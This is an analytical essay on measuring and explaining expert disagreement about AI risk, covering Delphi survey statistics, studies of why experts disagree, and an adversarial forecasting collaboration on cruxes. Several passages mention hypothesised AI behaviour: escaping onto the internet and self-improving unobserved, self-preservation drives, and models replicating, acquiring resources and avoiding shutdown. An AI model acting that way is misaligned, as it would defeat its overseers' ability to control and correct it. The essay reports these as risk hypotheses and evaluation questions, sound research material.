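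Saeri and colleagues list AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization among the risks on which experts disagreed more. Misalignment, where AI systems act against human goals or values, is the main target of alignment research but is not among the top five risks by mean severity. Experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, close to the figure for competitive dynamics. A funder who ranked risks by expert disagreement rather than mean severity would therefore probably move alignment research up the list. The change might not be dramatic, because dangerous capabilities and power centralization rank high on both lists.

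In a separate question, all 272 experts were asked to pick up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, and Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus". But when people choose three risks from a list of 24, their choices will scatter if many of them seem about equally bad, even if everyone agrees on how severe each risk is. The question measures how much the experts' priorities overlap, not how far apart their estimates of any one risk are.

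### Points or ratios

Suppose two experts put the probability of one disaster at 0.1% and 1%, and two others put the probability of another at 40% and 60%. The first pair's odds (the probability that the disaster happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) differ by a factor of about ten, but the standard deviation of their estimates is only 0.45 percentage points. The second pair's odds are 0.67 and 1.5, which differ by a factor of only 2.25, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Which pair disagrees more therefore depends on whether disagreement is measured by the standard deviation or by the ratio of the odds.

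Neither measure is always right, because a dispute is worth settling only if the experts fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. If a safeguard costs 500 and fully prevents a loss of 100,000, the threshold is 0.5%, and only the first pair's dispute is worth settling. Raising the safeguard's cost to 50,000 raises the threshold to 50%, and then only the second pair's dispute is worth settling.

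Ratios are usually more informative when a harm is so large that even a small probability would justify expensive precautions. A common measure based on ratios is the standard deviation of the log odds, which is 1.16 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second.

However, this measure is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. One expert in the Delphi study was more than 99.999% sure that the risk to AI welfare would cause no harm. If we take that as a 0.001% chance of harm, this expert differs by a factor of 1,000 from one who says 1%, and someone who says zero is infinitely far from both. Few people can reliably tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a million, so a ranking based on log odds could depend mostly on how people round very small numbers.

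### The ceiling effect

Ratings have a different problem, the limit that keeps dispersion low when the mean is high. The limit exists because (x − 1)(5 − x) is never negative for any rating x from 1 to 5. If we multiply this out and average it over the experts, we find that the average of x² is at most 6m − 5, where m is the mean rating. The variance is the average of x² minus m², so

variance ≤ 6m − 5 − m² = (m − 1)(5 − m)

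The variance reaches this limit only if every expert chooses 1 or 5. At a mean of 4.75, the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.97, which requires 15 of 16 experts to choose 5 and the other to choose 1. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A risk with a mean of 4.75 would therefore always rank below a risk with evenly spread ratings when ranked by dispersion.

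In the Delphi study, the limit on the standard deviation hardly affects the severity scores. Even at the highest mean, 3.49, the standard deviation could be as large as 1.94. The limit matters more for the catastrophe probabilities, which are close to the bottom of their scale. The largest possible standard deviation is 41 points for dangerous capabilities but only 33 for false information, because false information has a lower mean.

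One remedy is to divide the variance by its largest possible value. For probabilities, this gives disagreement's share of the total variance, shown in the last column of the table. But this adjustment can overcorrect. The 16 experts with a single dissenter would score 100%, the same as a panel split evenly between 1 and 5, even though most people would say the evenly split panel disagrees much more.

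The ceiling also affects judgements about consensus. Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable different groups, such as users and developers, are to each risk. They count a set of ratings as a consensus if at least 90% are within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% in their supplement) are exactly on it. By their count, 81% of the items with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

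Some of this contrast comes from the scale. If the median is 5, at least half of the ratings are 5, so the second condition is easy to meet. Suppose three of ten experts say 2, four say 3 and three say 4. Only 40% are on the median, so there is no consensus. Now suppose everyone becomes two points more worried, but the scale stops at 5. Three say 4 and seven say 5, which counts as a consensus by either version of the rule, even though the experts' underlying views are as far apart as before.

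The scale can't explain all of the agreement, because experts also reached consensus that the companies providing computing power and data are only minimally vulnerable to most risks, with a median of 2. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, reports the same pattern for industries and attributes the disagreement about moderately vulnerable ones to uncertainty about how AI adoption will affect them. That may be true, but the scale would produce some of this pattern even if experts were equally uncertain about every industry.

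### Camps and outliers

Two panels can have the same mean and standard deviation but disagree in different ways. Suppose a panel of eight experts splits into two camps, with four rating a risk 2 and four rating it 4. In another panel of eight, the experts broadly agree, with six rating the risk 3 and two outliers rating it 1 and 5. Both panels have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, distinguishes these panels: it is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. But it can also miss a minority. If eight of ten experts rate a risk 1 and two rate it 5, the interquartile range is again 0, although a fifth of the panel expects a catastrophe. The standard deviation, which takes every rating into account, is 1.6. A measure that ignores a minority is a poor guide to research when that minority might be right about something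 terrible.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) reports that foreign policy experts split clearly into two camps. Of those surveyed, 46% expect that only a few actors will be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expect that dozens of states and other groups will. Few gave an answer in between. The council suggests that one camp expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. If so, research on how the cost of AI development is changing might settle much of the dispute.

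The same experts mostly agreed on other questions. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. A ranking by dispersion could therefore mislead a funder, because the survey's gloomiest findings would come near the bottom.

For a question with only two answers, dispersion gives no information beyond the percentages. If a share q of the experts say yes, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.50 when 46% say yes, 0.40 when 80% do and 0.22 when 5% do. Ranking such questions by dispersion therefore ranks them by how close they are to an even split.

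Combining answers can hide disagreement too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who wants a modest slowdown and someone who wants a complete halt both belong to that majority, but the first person's view of the danger may be closer to that of someone who opposes any slowdown. The figure also measures what people want done, so it can't replace estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

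### When the spread comes from the question

Better statistics don't help if the experts are answering different questions. The clearest example in the Delphi study is AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could themselves be harmed. The severity scale covered harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, but not harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

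Experts' comments show that they understood this risk differently. One thought it overwhelmingly likely that there was no risk, but that if AI systems could suffer, people might quickly cause far more suffering than all of factory farming has. Another thought current systems were probably incapable of being harmed, but expected people to make damaging decisions because they wrongly believed otherwise. The first was rating harm to AI systems, while the second was mostly rating harm to humans. When asked who was vulnerable, a third expert chose only the developers of general-purpose AI, because they would bear responsibility for creating conscious beings.

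Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts, and they warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. But they also list it among the more disputed risks and attribute the difficulty to a lack of historical data. Their own account of how the question was framed suggests that the framing caused at least part of the disagreement. A funder who assumed that the spread in ratings reflected disagreement about a single risk might pay for research into machine consciousness, which wouldn't reconcile experts who were rating different harms. Asking two separate questions first would be much cheaper.

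Less exotic risks have similar problems. One expert asked whether harm meant the total harm done by AI or the extra harm compared with a world without it. If a hospital's AI tool made as many fatal mistakes as the method it replaced, two experts who agreed on all the facts could still give different answers, with one counting every death and the other counting none. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a discussion forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, experts might be blaming AI for dangers that would exist anyway.

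The severity scale can also create accidental disagreement. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, but "severe" losses still stop at $10 billion. A $50 billion loss falls between the two levels, so two experts who both expect one might disagree on whether to call it "severe" or "catastrophic". The threshold also strongly affects the averages. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million, produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

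Broad risk categories add to the spread of estimates. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes to build autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse widely available AI tools. An expert thinking of the first may give a very different probability from one thinking of the second. The high dispersion for this risk may therefore reflect several smaller disputes, which a funder would have to separate before choosing a study.

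### Who answers and how many

The spread of answers also depends on who takes part. Of the 826 invitees whose responses Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

Missing experts could change the spread of estimates as well as the mean. For weapons and cyberattacks, suppose the experts who took part represent a fifth of the field, with a mean of 21% and a standard deviation of 29 points. If the other four fifths would have given a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the whole field would have a mean of 8.2% and a standard deviation of 17 points, so the survey would overstate the disagreement. Missing experts can also make disagreement look smaller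 than it is. People who think a risk is imaginary seldom specialise in it, so a survey of specialists alone may find agreement because it leaves out the sceptics.

Small panels make rankings by dispersion especially unreliable. Suppose 33 experts put a risk at 5% and one puts it at 95%. That one expert raises the standard deviation from 0 to 15 points, but would raise it to only 7 in a panel of 163. Even without outliers, a standard deviation of 25 points estimated from 34 experts has a margin of error of about 6 points, or more if the answers are heavily skewed. The risks with the fewest raters will therefore tend to land near the top and bottom of the list by chance. Before acting on such a ranking, a funder should check whether it changes when a few experts are left out.

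Comparing the first and last rounds of the Delphi study would help separate lasting disputes from misunderstandings, but the published results give the final ratings without showing how far apart the experts were at the start. Even a gap that lasted through all three rounds might not be a considered disagreement. To save time, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the later rounds with each expert's earlier answers, so an expert who never reconsidered a rating looks the same as one who read the opposing arguments and rejected them. The comparison should include only the 214 experts who completed all three rounds, since the spread could otherwise shrink because dissenters dropped out.

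## Why do experts disagree about AI risk?

If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 40%, a study can bring them closer only if they disagree about something it can measure. They may instead mean different things by "catastrophe", or one of them may never have heard the other's main argument. The evidence so far, though weak, suggests that disagreement about existential risk comes mainly from different beliefs about how advanced AI will behave, especially about whether people can design it to be controllable. Researchers can test some of those beliefs now, but others concern systems that don't exist yet.

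### Five causes and what would remove them

Some disagreements would disappear if the question were clearer. Two experts may agree that AI companies would probably cause a disaster if left alone, yet give very different probabilities because only one of them expects governments to step in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked people about the risk of extinction and told them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removes the dispute about governments from the answers.

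Some experts disagree because they know different arguments. Someone who thinks people could simply switch off a dangerous AI system may not have heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, because those subgoals help achieve almost any goal. Reading and discussion could reduce this disagreement, though a person can understand an argument and still reject it.

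Experts who know the same arguments may still disagree because they have seen different evidence or hold different beliefs about cause and effect. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) compared what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that designers can control how AI behaves, and that gradual progress will give them time to improve safeguards, as happened with jet engines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling superintelligence is impossible, partly because modern AI emerges from a training process that people understand poorly. Research can inform this dispute, for example by testing whether methods that control today's models still work on more capable ones.

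People also differ over how much a theoretical argument should count. On the same podcast, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments for existential risk as speculation without a testable hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the risk for decades, described how an AI system could find a security flaw, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved. Experiments could test single steps of this scenario, but the two men might still disagree about whether the whole scenario counts as evidence. Neither is necessarily making a mistake. *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement for post-hoc assessments*, which is about researchers and policymakers, calls a disagreement faultless when it arises only because people give the same evidence different, but permissible, weights. Perhaps nothing will settle such a dispute about AI until the systems in question exist, and by then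 there may be little time to act on the answer.

No experiment would resolve disagreements about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human interaction, and better measurements of users' moods wouldn't settle that disagreement. Saeri and colleagues likewise think that more data would not settle who should be responsible for addressing AI risks.

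*Why do scientists disagree?* adds incompetence and personal interests to the list of causes, and notes that one dispute may have several causes at once. On the podcast, industry leaders were more likely than academics to express optimism about AI rather than neutrality. That could reflect what they stand to gain or what they know about the technology, and their job titles don't reveal which.

### Familiarity with the arguments

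Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* in 2025. He asked how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, encouraging experts to read existing work would be more useful than new research.

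The survey's two camps are clusters of beliefs. People in the "controllable tool" camp tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly. People in the "uncontrollable agent" camp tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Field showed that these beliefs are correlated, but that doesn't prove that experts divide into two separate groups. The same correlations could come from a single scale running from unworried to worried, with many people near the middle. The mean response on whether future AIs will be mere tools was 3.06 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.07, which fits either two moderate camps or one broad spread.

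The 78% who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks may also be less united than they seem. In the same survey, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

Many respondents didn't know the safety concepts. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the concepts were more worried. Among people who knew a good deal about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), only 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks were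 overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

Even this weak link doesn't show that reading changes minds, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey, and they were well read and very worried. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their concern to unfamiliarity with how AI works. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part.

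Field also ran a small experiment in which each person read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and one was an ordinary news story that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and people can't learn much from a few minutes' reading.

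A longer event had more effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 gave answers before and after that could be matched. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% didn't change their answer.

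Kestin and Soares found that the change depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

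The last row describes only two of the ten people, so it isn't evidence that experts in general would become less worried. The overall pattern is better supported. Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates, unlike in Field's survey. After an hour of discussion, the people who had known least beforehand tended to give the highest estimates.

The study had no control group, the speaker co-wrote it, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title. Some people may also have felt they ought to be persuaded. A sceptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers in the opposite direction. The study is therefore better evidence that newcomers' opinions are unsettled than that learning more leads people towards any particular view. A funder who measures disagreement should be wary of including newcomers, because part of the spread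 of opinion may depend on whom they heard last.

Among people who have already studied the question, discussion seems to achieve less. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 3% estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was the AI experts' average, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), while superforecasters said only 0.38%. The two groups hardly converged after extensive debate. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by then, so they can't have differed much over whether it would arrive. The sceptics did tend to expect more gradual change. (The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested four explanations for this kind of dispute with 22 forecasters.)

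### Where opposing arguments part ways

In a study that began as a working paper at the business school INSEAD, Truong and colleagues tried to find the sources of disagreement by analysing what podcast guests said about AI. They used AI language models to summarise each guest's views and break every argument into premises, which could be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. The models also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and produced a final version.

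The models then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for "root" disagreements, which don't follow from any earlier disagreement. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether catastrophe is plausible because they disagree about whether anyone can control advanced AI, so the disagreement about control is the root.

The revised version of September 2026 covers 493 episodes and about 7,500 opposed pairs on existential risk. It also covers AI's effects on jobs and on personal relationships:

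| Type of premise | Share of all premises, existential risk | Share of roots, existential risk | Share of roots, jobs | Share of roots, relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 29% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual | 39% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Value judgement | 17% | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definition | 5% | 4% | under 1% | 10% |

On existential risk, speakers mostly state facts, but they disagree mostly about causes and predictions. The share of disagreements attributed to causes may be too low, because the original paper found that forecasts about existential risk nearly always rest on causal beliefs or definitions that the speaker doesn't state. Values matter much more in the debate about relationships with chatbots, where people can agree on what a chatbot does for its users and still disagree about whether that is good.

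The result for causal premises is fairly stable. In the original version of December 2025, which covered slightly fewer episodes, they accounted for 37% of the root disagreements about existential risk, and forecasts accounted for 27%. The figures for values and definitions are much less reliable. Value judgements rose from 1% in the original to 11% in the revision, while definitions fell from 17% to 4%. The difference must come largely from the method, because people's values can't have changed that much between drafts. The original conclusion that the two sides don't significantly disagree about moral values now looks too strong, although such disagreements are still a minority.

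The method may also underestimate disagreement about values. In the original analysis, speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated, so the language models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, one of these was that the destruction of humanity is bad, which few people would dispute. A model that fills gaps with such uncontroversial statements will not find much moral conflict. Truong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models identified the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but attributed them to causal beliefs too often. The same bias could have inflated the study's main finding, which is that differences in causal beliefs explain the disagreement.

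Truong and colleagues have no separate category for disputes about standards of evidence. They counted one disagreement between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, over whether arguments for existential risk are testable, as factual. They counted another, over whether such arguments are falsifiable and coherent, as a value judgement. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from different standards of evidence, and some of the 19% of roots counted as factual may be disputes that no new fact would settle.

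The 7,500 pairs are drawn from fewer than 200 arguments, each used many times, so the sample is narrower than it looks. Most of the speakers never debated each other. They were public figures talking to the same interviewer, and the reasons they gave may not be the ones that convinced them. The percentages count clashes and don't measure how far apart the speakers' probabilities were, so if research settled every causal dispute, the spread of estimates might fall by much more or much less than 40%.

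### Which disagreements research could settle

A causal disagreement is worth funding research on only if someone can collect evidence that bears on it. In their original version, Truong and colleagues sorted 518 causal disagreements about existential risk into 63 questions and judged how well research could answer them. They thought experiments or simulations could directly address a few, such as what regulation would achieve. For many others, including whether safeguards can control advanced AI, they expected research to narrow the range of plausible answers but not settle the question. They thought evidence would help little in deciding whether danger comes from human misuse or is inherent in advanced AI. That last judgment may be too pessimistic, since experiments can at least show whether models cause harm that nobody asked for.

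A funder can't tell from an ordinary survey which disagreements are useful, because the survey records the 1% and the 40% but not what produced them. A better survey could separate some of the causes. To find out whether definitions matter, researchers could give a random half of the experts a more precise question and see whether their answers are closer together than the other half's. To find out whether unfamiliarity matters, they could show a random half the best arguments from both sides, which Field's passages didn't present. Asking separately how likely each outcome is and how much it matters would keep some of the disagreement about values out of the probability estimates.

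Different causal beliefs can be hard to distinguish from different standards of evidence. An expert who has good reason to think AI is controllable and an expert who dismisses theoretical arguments may both put the risk at 1%. Researchers could ask each of them what result would change their estimate, and by how much. If a sceptic says that a certain experiment could raise their estimate from 1% to 10%, a funder could pay for that experiment. If they say that nothing likely to happen in the next ten years would change their estimate, a study aimed at changing their mind would probably be a waste of money.

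## Can opposing experts find the questions that would settle their dispute?

Opposing experts can find questions whose answers would change their views, but so far the effects look small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the answer to the best question the two sides found would close only about 5% of the gap between them by 2030. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the project in full, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

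### Two months of argument

The project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The eleven sceptics came from the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them.

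Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. That is far stricter than the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths.

Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. Participants also argued on a private forum, and most of the sceptics questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

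Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no", using the fact that a person's overall forecast must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each answer. For example, if someone's overall forecast is 20%, and they give "yes" a 35% chance and would raise their forecast to 28% after a "yes", their forecast after a "no" must be (20 − 0.35 × 28) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%.

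Over the two months, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth, but little of this was due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's forecasts fell in total, including 30 from one participant who went from 60% to 30%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

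### Understanding without agreement

To check whether the two sides had listened to each other, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' own list included the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everybody and the lack of real examples behind the theory. Concerned participants produced nearly the same list when they tried to make the sceptics' case. The sceptics did about as well at making the concerned side's case, citing rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives for developers to be careless.

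Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" in their summary, and "strong evidence" in their conclusion, that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged participants' summaries of the other side's arguments themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some participants volunteered that their opponents had misread their arguments or the facts. A person can also list an argument correctly without grasping why anyone finds it convincing. Still, the two groups' risk estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart after dozens of hours of supervised discussion, which is much more than most people who disagree about AI ever have.

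### How much an answer would change one person's mind

The researchers ranked the cruxes by how much each one mattered, measured as an expected change in belief. They call this measure the value of information, although in the safeguard examples the value of information was an expected improvement in a decision.

It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old probability p:

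D(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

This is zero if the belief doesn't change, and it grows as q moves away from p. If a crux has a chance c of a "yes", then

value of information = c × D(belief after "yes", belief now) + (1 − c) × D(belief after "no", belief now)

The best possible crux would reveal whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Its value equals the entropy of the person's current belief, so dividing another crux's value by that entropy shows how close that crux comes to the maximum. The formula for a crux's value is the same as the formula for the BALD score in active learning, with the crux's two possible answers in place of the committee's models.

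Suppose a concerned participant puts catastrophe at 25%. A crux has a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, which the institute uses, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| D(6.2%, 25%), if "yes" | 0.0536 |
| D(29.7%, 25%), if "no" | 0.0025 |
| Value of the crux: 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 | 0.0127 |
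| Value of the oracle: entropy at 25% | 0.2442 |
| **Share of the oracle's value** | **5.2%** |

Half of the concerned participants had at least one question this good among the 37, compared with 9.5% of the sceptics. For a sceptic whose forecast is 1%, a question this good has a 20% chance of raising the forecast to 3.37% and otherwise lowers it to 0.41%. The sceptic's forecast moves by much less in percentage points, but someone who is already 99% sure also has much less to learn from an oracle.

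These percentages don't show whether an answer would be useful. The concerned participant would buy the safeguard that costs 10 and fully averts a loss of 100 if the forecast was 25%, but not if it was 6.2%, so the crux saves 0.2 × (10 − 6.2) = 0.76 on average. The sceptic would go without the safeguard at 0.41%, 1% or 3.37%, so the sceptic's crux would not change that decision, even though it is the more informative of the two by the institute's measure.

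### Each side has its own questions

The questions that mattered most to one group usually meant little to the other. This table gives the median share of an oracle's value for some of the leading cruxes:

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | under 0.01% |
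| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become 90% sure that a technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

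Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants seem to have reasoned that if people they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something convincing must have happened, so they probably didn't mean that they would just follow the crowd. This trust was limited. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their forecasts at all, and one explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

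This result is disappointing as a guide to choosing research. Knowing that some unspecified future evidence would persuade superforecasters doesn't help a funder decide which research to support.

The finding about dangerous capabilities is more useful. By share of the oracle's value, the dangerous-capabilities question comes second for the sceptics, and it is also among the leading questions for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues stress how little the two lists of top cruxes overlap, but they rank by absolute value, which is tiny for every sceptic. Sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would count.

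Not every demonstration would help settle the dispute, though. Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. One was whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models in different domains pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources. One concerned participant thought this would be easy to show, so would learn little from it. A sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it and expected more such papers. If an alignment team produced another, it might be good science but change neither group's view.

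### Whether an answer would bring two people together

A crux can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The institute therefore has a separate measure, the value of discrimination. It starts with the disagreement between two people whose probabilities are a and b, which is the sum of the divergences in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a). The terms combine into a simple product:

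disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

This measure multiplies the gap in points by the gap in ratios. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the crux has an answer. A crux is convergent if this value is positive and divergent if it is negative.

The researchers illustrate this with two invented people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, will arrive:

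| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of doom | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of doom if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of doom if it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement now is 0.59 × 2.17 = 1.28. If AGI arrives, both will say 60% and the disagreement will be zero. If it doesn't, Bob will move slightly further from Alice, and the disagreement will be 0.596 × 2.57 = 1.53. The researchers weight these outcomes using the geometric mean of Alice's and Bob's odds. Alice's odds are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so each outcome gets an even chance. The expected disagreement is half of 1.53, or about 0.77, and the value of discrimination is about 0.52.

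The expected fall of 0.52 in the disagreement is a compromise between Alice's and Bob's views, and neither of them expects it. Alice is nearly certain that AGI will arrive and change Bob's mind, so she expects the disagreement to fall by about 1.27. Bob is nearly certain that it won't, so he expects the disagreement to rise by about 0.23.

A crux can be convergent only if the two people disagree about how likely it is. Consistent forecasters expect their own forecasts to stay the same on average. If Alice and Bob gave the crux the same probability, the average gap between their forecasts after learning the answer would equal today's gap. The average size of the gap, ignoring whose forecast is higher, therefore couldn't be smaller than it is today. The same is true of the institute's measure. A funder who wants a study to bring two experts closer together should therefore ask them to predict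 its result first. If they make the same prediction, they have no reason to expect the study to reduce their disagreement, however important the topic is.

### The best crux

The most convergent question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". This was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions of the question. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

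For the pair in the middle of the ranking, who appear under the aliases Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe, now | If "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The opposing experts are 22.7 points apart, and their combined chance of a "yes" is 22.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the disagreement to fall by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. The gap would be 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 points after a "no". Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, so the expected fall is about one point by either method.

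Blake's forecast would hardly move after either answer. A "yes" would widen the gap because Yael would become more worried, so all of the expected narrowing comes from a "no", which would make her slightly less worried. Yael herself doesn't expect to end up closer to Blake, since her forecast averages 22.9% under her own probabilities for the two answers. The expected narrowing appears only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than she does.

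Blake isn't typical of the sceptics, whose median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% on a "yes". But the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect their forecast to move much, because a 10% chance of rising to 1% would already account for the whole 0.1%. If the concerned group are right about how likely a "yes" is, the sceptics have more to learn than they think. When the researchers recalculated the sceptics' value of information using the concerned group's probabilities, the median for this question rose about 120-fold.

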